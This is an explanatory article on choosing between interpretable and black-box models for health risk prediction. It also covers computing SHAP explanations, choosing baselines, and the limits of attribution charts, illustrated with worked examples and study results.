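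Developers can first turn free text into meaningful features, as Rudin's team did with repair reports in New York. If a black box extracts those features, however, users can follow only how the model uses them. A readable score that includes "signs of fluid on the X-ray" still depends on how accurately the fluid was detected.

Interpretable models can also take more time and staff to build. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* notes that black boxes perform well with little effort, which gives companies a reason to market explanations as an alternative to interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to make the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work and that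 many organisations lack the staff to build them, but replies that a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time when the stakes are high. That is convincing for a national screening programme, but less so for a small charity with no analyst. The objection is weaker for explainable boosting machines, which can be built with free software and take about as long to train as popular black boxes.

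### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

The main alternatives to interpretable models for tables of health data are *boosted trees*, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which sum the predictions of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. A newer alternative is the *tabular foundation model*, a neural network trained on many tables that can make predictions from a new one without further training.

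Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten models on answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey. The task was to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Five of the models scored as follows:

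| Model | Type | 37 features | 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Interpretable | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL | Foundation model | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The differences are too small to matter to anyone choosing whom to screen. The choice of features mattered far more. Every model scored about 0.05 higher when the researchers included two features that could reveal the outcome: a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. The boosting machine scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

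The data suited interpretable models because survey answers are already meaningful features. The task was also easier than predicting who will have a heart attack, because the models had to identify people who knew they had already had one.

Across a wider range of problems, boosting machines do worse. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets, on subjects from wine quality to bank customers. It rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict who will win. The boosting machine scored 1,236 after tuning and CatBoost 1,475, which means CatBoost should beat the boosting machine on about four datasets in five. Elo scores don't measure the size of each win, but the researchers also compared each model's error with that of the best model on each dataset. On average, the best model's error was 15% lower than the boosting machine's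 and 8% lower than CatBoost's.

Foundation models did especially well on the smaller datasets, with up to 10,000 training records. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for these models, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. A district programme with a few thousand records might therefore gain more from a black box than a national survey would.

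Simple models can fail badly when features interact in complicated ways. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost 0.815 on one dataset (1 is a perfect score), but on another they scored 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree, which can represent interactions, reached 0.844 on the second dataset. A poor result from the simplest model is a reason to try a richer interpretable model before turning to a black box.

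The gap was smaller in a health example, *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* (Zhou, Luo and Du, 2026), which used measurements from heart tracings to detect thickened heart muscle. With one set of measurements, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.986 and logistic regression had 0.974. With another, the figures were 0.983 and 0.952. The study didn't include an explainable boosting machine, which might have closed some of the gap. The paper calls the XGBoost model "interpretable" because it was explained with SHAP. A health service that sees this word in a sales brochure should ask whether it describes the model itself or an explanation added afterwards.

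### The asthma pattern and what reading a model can catch

Accuracy scores can't reveal every fault in a model. In the 1990s, for example, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home. Their most accurate model was a neural network, but a more readable model, made of rules, contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The researchers realised that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see, so they decided not to use it on patients. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model that included pairs of features. It was as accurate as the black boxes they tried, and its graphs showed the asthma pattern.

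Some made-up numbers show why the pattern was both accurate and dangerous. Suppose that 11 of every 100 pneumonia patients without asthma die. With the same care, 16 of every 100 patients with asthma would die, but intensive care reduces this to 8. The records contain only the 8. A model that predicts an 8% risk for the next patient with asthma is right as long as hospitals keep giving such patients intensive care. If a hospital uses the 8% as a reason to send her home, it removes the care that made the prediction true. The problem would never show up in test data from the same hospitals, because those patients received intensive care too.

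A SHAP chart for a patient with asthma would probably have shown the same pattern. With the additive model, though, a doctor can see every curve without having to pick the right patient first, and can then flatten the asthma curve without changing the others. Such edits have limits. In the heart attack study, the interpretable boosting machine detected 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. Deleting everything the model had learned about sex reduced the gap by only about two-thirds, because other features were partial proxies for sex. A more careful edit almost closed the gap, but so did setting separate thresholds for men and women, which works equally well with a black box. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found almost the same gap in XGBoost, so interpretability had not made the original model any fairer.

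### Using SHAP to build a better interpretable model

Developers can also use a black box to improve an interpretable model and then discard the black box. *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data* (Yan, 2026) did this with the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in the Lothian region of Scotland, 3.85% of whom had a fall or related injury within a year. The interpretable model was a Cox regression, a standard equation for estimating how soon an event will happen. Its designers must decide which features to include, which need curves rather than straight lines, and which interact. This is hard to do by hand when there are dozens of candidates.

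Yan trained a black box called a random survival forest on the same records, explained it with SHAP and turned the results into recommendations for the Cox model. These were to drop 15 of the 59 features, to use curves for age, frailty, BMI and the deprivation of the area, and to let the effect of age vary with frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and one type of diuretic. The table compares the results, and includes a second run that began with all 409 available features:

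| | C-index | Parameters | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 features, original Cox model | 0.715 | 73 | 0.961 |
| 59 features, with recommendations | 0.719 | 70 | 0.962 |
| 409 features, original Cox model | 0.713 | 423 | 0.846 |
| 409 features, with recommendations | 0.722 | 129 | 0.952 |

The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who falls first. An improvement from 0.715 to 0.719 means the model ranks about four more pairs in every thousand correctly, which few patients or clinics would notice. The gain with 409 features is more useful, since the new model has less than a third of the parameters and its predicted risks are less exaggerated. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Yan tested the models only on held-back records from the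 same region, so they may perform worse elsewhere.

Using SHAP to help build a Cox model is safer than showing it to patients. If SHAP overstates a feature's importance, the Cox model will be slightly worse. The developer should be able to detect this with test data, but a patient has no similar way to tell that a chart is misleading.

### Readable models and large errors

None of this shows that end users will judge a model better because they can read it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they do in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public in the US. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prediction. The formula had either two or eight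 features. Since the predictions were the same, any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at working out what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model's prices than by adjusting them.

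The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. Anyone who understood the formula could have seen why. Yet in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who didn't. Seeing the formula therefore increased over-reliance on a bad prediction, and it did not reduce under-reliance on good ones.

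There was no such difference in the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model, which may have made them notice the odd apartment. The difference reappeared in the fourth experiment, but went away when participants were warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had given people too much to look at. This fits their finding that people who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest errors on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments.

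The participants were judging house prices, and a patient may look harder at a prediction about her own body. But like the users of a health app, they had no training, and they had more practice with the model than most patients would get. The researchers, who were experts, used the formula to work out where the model would fail and designed the odd apartment accordingly. Seeing the formula distracted the lay participants from that weakness.

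An interpretable model can be harder to understand than a chart explaining a black box. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten hospital doctors in Pavia to review predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to stay in hospital. The predictions came from the ALFABETO project, which had built both a black box and a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that links features in a diagram of probabilities. For each patient, the doctors saw the network's explanation, a SHAP chart of the black box and a small decision tree that approximated the black box. They rated SHAP the easiest to understand and the most useful for deciding what to do, and ranked the Bayesian network last on both.

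The doctors' preference is weak evidence that SHAP helped them. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the doctors accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The study cannot show which explanation, if any, was responsible, because the doctors saw all three before answering and never recorded their own view first. Many of the wrong predictions may have been borderline, and "wrong" meant only that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic.

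### A rule for choosing

A health service should choose the simplest model whose loss of accuracy makes no practical difference to the decision. To apply this rule, it has to build or ask for more than one model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving on to generalised additive models and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. A health service can put the same requirement in its contract with a supplier.

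It should then express the difference in accuracy as a number of people. Suppose a clinic can offer 100 blood tests a week. If the points score finds 14 people with diabetes among the 100 it ranks highest, and both the boosting machine and the black box find 15, the clinic may reasonably prefer the score, which its workers can add up and check. If the boosting machine finds 19 and the black box 20, the boosting machine is the better choice, because it finds five more people a week than the score and analysts can still inspect it. If the black box finds 20 and the others 14, the clinic should normally use the black box, provided that it also performs well in local tests and that experts have looked for patterns like the one with asthma.

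The clinic should test whichever model it chooses with the people who will use it, including on cases the model gets badly wrong.

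## Computing a SHAP explanation

A SHAP explanation divides the gap between a prediction and the baseline among the model's features. This requires a rule for sharing joint effects unless each feature always adds the same amount. For example, if obesity raises the model's estimate more for older people than for younger ones, part of the gap is due to age and obesity jointly and has to be divided between them.

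Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Other researchers had applied it to single predictions before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, represent a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature, and that Shapley's rule is the only way of choosing those numbers that has three desirable properties.

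### The Shapley formula

The contribution of feature i to one person's prediction is:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φᵢ | The contribution of feature i, such as age (φ is the Greek letter phi) |
| S | A set of features, not including i, whose values are already known |
| s and n | The number of features in S, and the number in the whole model |
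| v(S) | The model's average prediction when only the features in S are known |
| v(S ∪ {i}) | The average prediction when feature i is known as well |
| ! | Factorial: 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1 |
| Σ | Add up the results for every possible S, including the empty set |

The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i becomes known. This change can depend on which other features are already known, so the formula takes a weighted average over every set S of other features. The weight in the first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are in random order.

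The three properties are these:

- *Local accuracy*: the contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- *Missingness*: a feature gets a contribution of zero if the person has the same value as the baseline.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, the feature's contribution does not fall.

Local accuracy matters most for a chart because it means that the bars add up to the full difference between the model's prediction and the baseline. This holds whether or not the model is accurate.

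Joyce's cancer chart illustrates missingness. Rago and colleagues compared women with a baseline woman and men with a baseline man, so Joyce's chart could not have a bar for sex, however QCancer uses it. She differs from the baseline woman on only six of the 15 features, so the six bars on her chart are the only ones that could be longer than zero.

### A worked example

Daniel, an imaginary man of 61, is obese and has a family history of type 2 diabetes. A model with three features puts his risk of developing the disease at 0.34, or 34%, while the average prediction for the local population is 0.10. The analyst first needs the model's average prediction for every combination of known features:

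| What is known about Daniel | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Age | 0.18 |
| Obesity | 0.16 |
| Family history | 0.12 |
| Age and obesity | 0.30 |
| Age and family history | 0.20 |
| Obesity and family history | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.34 |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when no other feature is known (0! × 2! ÷ 3! = 2/6), 1/6 when one is known and 1/3 when both are. The contributions are:

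Age = 1/3 × (0.18 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.30 − 0.16) + 1/6 × (0.20 − 0.12) + 1/3 × (0.34 − 0.18) = 0.117

Obesity = 1/3 × (0.16 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.30 − 0.18) + 1/6 × (0.18 − 0.12) + 1/3 × (0.34 − 0.20) = 0.097

Family history = 1/3 × (0.12 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.20 − 0.18) + 1/6 × (0.18 − 0.16) + 1/3 × (0.34 − 0.30) = 0.027

Before rounding, they add up to 0.24, which is the gap between 0.34 and 0.10.

Another way to get the same answer is to reveal the three facts one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and record how much each fact changes the prediction:

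| Order | Age | Obesity | Family history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, obesity, family history | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Age, family history, obesity | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Obesity, age, family history | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Obesity, family history, age | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Family history, age, obesity | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Family history, obesity, age | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
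| Average | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.24 |

Age comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its changes in those positions each have a weight of 1/3. A plain average of the four changes for each feature would give 0.115, 0.095 and 0.025, leaving 0.005 of the gap unexplained.

Every row adds up to 0.24, but the rows divide the gap very differently, so a correct total doesn't show that an analyst has divided it sensibly.

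The example also shows that SHAP splits joint effects equally among the features involved. Age alone adds 0.08 to the baseline and obesity alone adds 0.06, but together they add 0.20. The extra 0.06 appears only when both are known, so SHAP gives half to each. A further 0.02 appears only when all three features are known, and SHAP splits it three ways. Age's 0.117 is therefore the sum of 0.08 from age alone, 0.03 from its joint effect with obesity and about 0.007 from the joint effect of all three features, but a reader who sees only the total can't recover these parts.

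### What "0.117 for age" means

Learning Daniel's age raises the model's prediction by 11.7 percentage points, averaged over all the orders in which someone could learn the three facts about him.

Age's contribution of 11.7 points describes the model's calculation. It does not mean that Daniel's risk would be 22.3% if he were younger. When everything except his age is known, the average prediction is 18%, as the table of predictions shows. To get a prediction for a particular age, such as 40, the analyst would have to run the model again. The contribution also does not mean that each year of age adds a fixed amount, or that age causes 11.7 points of Daniel's risk, because the model may have learned a pattern that exists for some other reason, as with asthma and pneumonia. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists similar misreadings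 in published papers, including the claim that a feature with a larger contribution is more important for the disease itself.

The SHAP value for Daniel's age is also relative to the ages in the local population, so a chart that omits this comparison leaves out part of the result.

### Removing one feature at a time

A simpler method, Occlusion-1, starts from the full prediction and resets one feature at a time to its baseline value. If the analyst treats each feature in turn as unknown, Daniel's results are 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16 for age, 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14 for obesity and 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04 for family history.

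These add up to 0.34 rather than 0.24. That total matches Daniel's prediction only by coincidence. It is too high because removing either age or obesity takes away their whole joint effect, so the method counts that effect twice. Adding each feature to the baseline by itself gives 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02, or 0.16 in total, which is too low because it leaves out the joint effects.

The discrepancy can be much larger in practice. Rago and colleagues also produced an Occlusion-1 explanation for Joyce, in which difficulty swallowing raised her risk by 30.8 points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while her body mass index lowered it by 2.2. These contributions add up to about 108 points, but her total risk is 31.9%.

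Each of those figures is still correct as the change in predicted risk when one factor is removed. If Joyce had no difficulty swallowing and everything else were the same, QCancer would estimate her risk at about 1%. That is easier to put into words than a SHAP value, which is one reason Rago and colleagues tested Occlusion-1. But stacking its results in a chart would be misleading, because they are not parts of a whole.

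### Choosing the baseline and filling in unknown features

The formula leaves the analyst to decide what to compare the person with, how to treat unknown features, which scale to use and how to do the calculation. Two competent analysts can therefore produce different SHAP charts for the same prediction, and both charts will still satisfy the three properties.

The baseline should match the question the user is likely to ask. Compared with the local population, Daniel's age contributes 0.117 and his obesity 0.097. But he may want to know why his risk is high for a man of 61. If the analyst compares him with people who are all 61 but otherwise resemble the population, the baseline becomes 0.18. Age then contributes nothing, obesity 0.13 and family history 0.03. The explanation now emphasizes his weight, although his data and the model are the same.

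A poor choice of comparison dataset can go unnoticed. According to the manual for the SHAP software library, if the analyst supplies a dataset of zeros, the program treats a missing feature as zero. In a health model, that could mean comparing Daniel with someone whose age and body mass index are both 0.

Most models can't make a prediction with a feature left blank, so the analyst also has to decide how to fill in the unknown features. To get the 0.18 for age alone, an analyst could take a sample of local people, change everyone's age to 61, leave their weight and family history as they are, and average the model's predictions. This is the *interventional* approach. The *conditional* approach averages the predictions for people who really are 61. The two approaches agree when the features are unrelated, which is rare in health data.

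Suppose a model ignores age completely and gives a risk of 15% to anyone who is obese and 5% to everyone else. If 30% of the population is obese, the average prediction is 8%. If 50% of people aged 61 are obese, the average prediction for them is 10%. For an obese person of 61, the two approaches divide the gap between 15% and 8% as follows:

| | Age | Obesity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 points | 7 points | 7 points |
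| Conditional | 1 point | 6 points | 7 points |

Age gets a point under the conditional approach because knowing someone's age helps to predict the model's output for them, even though the model never uses age. The interventional approach is therefore better for finding out which features a model uses. However, changing one feature at a time can create people who could hardly exist, such as a very tall adult with a child's weight, and the model's predictions for them may be meaningless.

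Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but suggested treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation, so the name covers both the conditional version and this simpler, interventional one. Sarpong and Commey recommend using the interventional version by default for tabular data and discussing the conditional version where features are closely linked. They consider a Shapley value underdetermined unless the analyst states which version it is.

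### Probability or log-odds

Daniel's contributions are in probabilities, so 0.117 means 11.7 percentage points. But for a yes-or-no prediction from XGBoost, SHAP's tree software explains the log-odds unless the analyst asks for something else. If the eight predictions for Daniel are put on that scale and the calculation repeated, the result is:

| | Baseline | Age | Obesity | Family history | Prediction |
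|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.34 |
| Log-odds | −2.20 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.17 | −0.66 |

(Software would average the log-odds of individual people instead of converting averages, so its figures would differ slightly.)

The 0.75 for age means that age multiplies Daniel's odds by about 2.1, not that it adds 75 percentage points to his risk. How much this changes a risk depends on the starting point. A risk of 10% rises to 19%, while a risk of 50% rises to 68%. An analyst therefore can't convert each bar to percentage points separately and expect the results to add up. They have to recalculate the contributions on the probability scale, which the software allows only with the interventional approach.

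Some models output a relative score instead of a probability. *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (Le and Ton, 2025) describes neural networks that use people's answers to 38 survey questions to score their risk of 13 chronic diseases from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 suggests a higher risk than average. Because the scores are relative, a contribution of 0.1 does not mean ten percentage points of risk.

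### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Three features have eight possible combinations, and each additional feature doubles that number. Le and Ton's 38 features have about 275 billion combinations, so calculating the formula directly is impractical.

*KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It tries a sample of the combinations, records the average prediction for each and finds the simple sum that fits these predictions best:

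prediction ≈ baseline + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if its feature is known and 0 if not. The fit gives each combination of k known features a weight of (n − 1) ÷ [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. Combinations with very few or very many known features get the most weight. The baseline and the full prediction get infinite weight, which forces the sum to match them exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the combinations gives the exact Shapley values.

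For Daniel, the result is 0.10 plus 0.117, 0.097 and 0.027. This sum matches the model's prediction when none or all of his features are known, but not when only some are. For example, when only his age is known, the sum gives 0.217, while the model predicts 0.18. No simple sum could match all eight predictions, because age and obesity have a joint effect.

With only a sample of combinations, the contributions are estimates, and another random sample would give slightly different ones. *kernelshap*, an R package, calculates exact values for up to eight features by default and partly relies on sampling when there are more. The version from RAPIDS, a set of data science tools, uses 2,048 samples plus two for each feature, which would be 2,124 for Le and Ton's models. More samples reduce the noise but take longer. Le and Ton reduced the computation by explaining predictions for 500 randomly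 chosen people and summarising their comparison data as 100 representative points.

*TreeSHAP* avoids sampling, but it works only for models made of decision trees, such as XGBoost or the Nigerian HIV model. A tree applies a short series of tests, so the program can follow its branches and work out what proportion of the combinations of known features would reach each end point, without running the model on each combination. It then adds up the results across the trees.

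The computing time grows roughly with the product of the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the tree's depth. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used this method on a model of deaths among US adults. The model had 79 features and 6,765 trees, each up to four questions deep. The product is about 1.7 million, while 79 features have about 600 billion trillion combinations. For a kidney disease model with 333 features, they estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to explain the whole dataset.

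An earlier method for trees was also fast, but it used only the order in which each tree tests the features, which is like using one row of the table of Daniel's six orders. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that this method is inconsistent: if a model changed to depend more on a feature, the contribution the method assigns to that feature could fall.

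TreeSHAP is exact only for the analyst's chosen definition of "unknown". If the analyst supplies a comparison dataset, the current software uses the interventional approach. Otherwise, it estimates the averages from the number of training records that went down each branch, which is closer to the conditional approach. Leaving out the dataset changes both the definition and the baseline, perhaps without the analyst realising it.

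A health service should ask its analyst or supplier to write these choices down. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this, which includes the output being explained, the baseline, the treatment of unknown features, the number of samples and any known weaknesses. Their example, for a credit-risk model, is one paragraph long.

### Charts for one person and for a population

A *waterfall chart* shows the explanation of one prediction. It starts at the baseline at the bottom. Each row moves the total right with a red bar or left with a blue one, and the top row ends at the prediction. Daniel's chart would start at 0.10, then move to 0.127 with family history, 0.223 with obesity and 0.34 with age.

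The rows are ordered by the size of their contributions, with the largest at the top. They are not steps that the model takes, and the running totals are not predictions. On Daniel's chart, the running total is 0.223 after family history and obesity are added, but the model's average prediction with those two features known is 0.18. By default, the software shows ten rows and combines the smallest contributions into one of them, so a feature without its own row may still have had some effect.

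The chart also doesn't show how a contribution would change with the feature's value. The documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot* uses a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 greatly lowers the prediction, which seems backwards. Only a second chart, covering many people, shows that small gains lower the model's prediction more than no gains at all.

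A *summary chart*, or beeswarm, covers a whole population. Each row is a feature and each dot is a person. The dot's horizontal position shows how much the feature contributed to that person's prediction, and its colour shows whether the person's value for that feature is high or low. If the dots for high blood pressure lie to the right, the model generally gives higher risks to people who have it.

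The software ranks the features by the average size of their contributions, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, this favours features with a moderate effect on many people over those with a large effect on a few. Suppose age moves everyone's risk by 2 points, while a rare blood disorder moves it by 40 points for one person in 100 and not at all for the rest. Age averages 2 points and the disorder 0.4, so age ranks higher. In the plot for the person with the disorder, however, the disorder has by far the longest bar.

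Lundberg and colleagues found that many medical tests in their mortality model had little effect on most people's predicted risk but greatly raised it for a few people with extreme results. The same value can also affect one person's predicted risk more than another's. In that model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

A programme manager can therefore use a summary chart to see what a model relies on across a district, but a health worker can't use it to tell a patient why her own risk is high. The ranking doesn't show what causes a disease either. In Le and Ton's study, employment was the most influential factor for eight of the 13 diseases, after they set aside three measures of general health as likely consequences of illness. Their models didn't include age, and employment acted as a proxy for it. Among retired people,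 9.5% had had a heart attack, compared with 0.8% of students.

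## Checking whether the explanation matches the model

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes, even if the model predicts poorly. Calculating SHAP values correctly doesn't guarantee this. A model with 20 features has over a million possible sets of features whose values could be known, and SHAP reduces the predictions for all of them to 20 bars, one per feature. The bars always add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, but very different models can produce the same bars.

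### Two features that always agree

Suppose half the people in a dataset smoke. Every smoker has ticked "yes" on a questionnaire and has a smoking code in their GP record, and non-smokers have neither. A model predicts 1 (refer) for anyone who ticked "yes" and 0 for everyone else, ignoring the GP code. The average prediction is 0.5, so a smoker's SHAP values must add up to 0.5, the difference between their prediction and the average.

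How SHAP divides the gap depends on whether the analyst fills in unknown features from the whole population (interventional) or only from people who match what is already known (conditional):

| What is known about the smoker | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Questionnaire answer | 1 | 1 |
| GP code | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for the questionnaire answer** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
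| **Credit for the GP code** | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the interventional approach, learning the GP code never changes the prediction, so the code gets no credit. Under the conditional approach, each fact can be inferred from the other. Whichever is learned first gets the whole 0.5, so each averages 0.25 over the two possible orders.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the same arithmetic in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for the interventional approach. They are interested in which inputs cause the model's output to change. Changing the questionnaire answer changes the output, but changing the GP code does not, however closely the two are correlated in real life. Janzing and colleagues therefore think Lundberg and Lee's interventional shortcut was right and their conditional definition was wrong, and they warn other researchers against "improving" SHAP by estimating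 the conditional averages more accurately.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice of approach a catch-22. The interventional approach can't reveal that one feature is a proxy for another. If a model ignores ethnicity but uses a postcode that reveals it, ethnicity gets a contribution of zero. The approach also relies on predictions for impossible people, such as someone whose BMI doesn't match their height and weight. The chart therefore partly reflects how the model handles impossible inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit.

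The conditional approach avoids impossible people, but the analyst has to estimate how every set of features varies with the rest. The chart also changes if the same fact appears twice in the data. For example, suppose the model uses only age and obesity to make a prediction for Daniel, the imaginary 61-year-old man who is obese. It predicts 10% with neither feature, 18% with age alone, 16% with obesity alone and 30% with both, so SHAP gives 11 points to age and 9 to obesity. If the data also include a doctor's diagnosis of obesity that always agrees with the BMI, age gets 12 points and each record of obesity gets 4. The predictions have not changed, but age now looks three times as important as either record of obesity.

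*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which accounts for how features affect one another in the real world. Smoking could then get some of the credit for high blood pressure that it helped cause. But to use this method, someone has to know, or assume, which features cause which.

The interventional version of SHAP is more faithful for a patient who wants to check her record, because correcting a wrong GP code would not change this model's prediction. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination has good reason to want the conditional version.

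### The same patient with two baselines

Kumar and colleagues draw on research showing that people explain an event by asking why it happened rather than something else. A SHAP chart explains a prediction by comparing it with a baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the reasons that a patient receives.

Ruth, an imaginary woman of 50, has a BMI of 26 and a systolic blood pressure of 150. A simple model gives a 2% risk of heart disease to a healthy 40-year-old with a BMI of 22 and a blood pressure of 120. It adds 0.2 percentage points for each year of age above 40, 1 for each unit of BMI above 22 and 0.1 for each unit of blood pressure above 120, so Ruth's risk is 11%. The average patient at her clinic is 55, with a BMI of 28 and a blood pressure of 135.

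| Baseline | Baseline risk | Age | BMI | Blood pressure | Ruth's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient at the clinic | 12.5% | −1 | −2 | +1.5 | 11% |
| Healthy 40-year-old | 2% | +2 | +4 | +3 | 11% |

In a chart that compares Ruth with the average patient, her weight lowers her predicted risk more than any other factor, but in one that compares her with a healthy 40-year-old, her weight raises it the most. Both charts are exact, and this model has no correlated features or joint effects that could explain the difference. A nurse who sees the first chart might congratulate Ruth on her weight, while a nurse who sees the second might advise her to lose some.

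The average prediction can also be a strange baseline to compare someone with because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, there may be no possible person whose prediction equals it. If a model gives half its patients a risk of 1% and the other half 39%, the baseline is 20%, even though the model gives no patient that risk.

### What the bars can't reveal about small changes

Ruth might take "+4 for BMI" to mean that the model would predict a lower risk if she lost weight. She would be right about this model, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that she can't rely on this inference with more flexible models.

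Their theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*, which includes SHAP. In symbols, for a model f and a person x:

- Complete: φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f
- Linear: if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then φⱼ is the same as it would be for fⱼ alone

Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linearity means that when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's bar depends only on that feature's effect.

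Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher blood pressure would raise the model's prediction, and answers "yes" whenever the blood pressure bar is positive. The *sensitivity* of this rule is the chance that it gives "yes" when the true answer is yes. Its *specificity* is the chance that it gives "no" when the true answer is no. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each on the model for which the rule does worst, and prove that for any rule based only on the attribution:

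sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the bars is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to judging whether the model responds to a feature at all.

The proof works because a SHAP value depends on how the model behaves near the baseline as well as near the patient. Someone can give Ruth's blood pressure bar any length by changing the model only for people very unlike her. Two models that respond to her blood pressure in opposite ways can therefore produce the same bar.

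An example from Kumar and colleagues shows how a SHAP value can mislead. A model has one feature and the formula f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². If x is a measure of sleep with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is a health score, then the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so her SHAP value for sleep is +2. She might conclude that more sleep would raise her score, but 2 is the highest score the model can give, so any change in her sleep would lower it.

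Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results because their Shapley values were close to zero. A Shapley value of zero can also mean that effects in opposite directions cancelled out.

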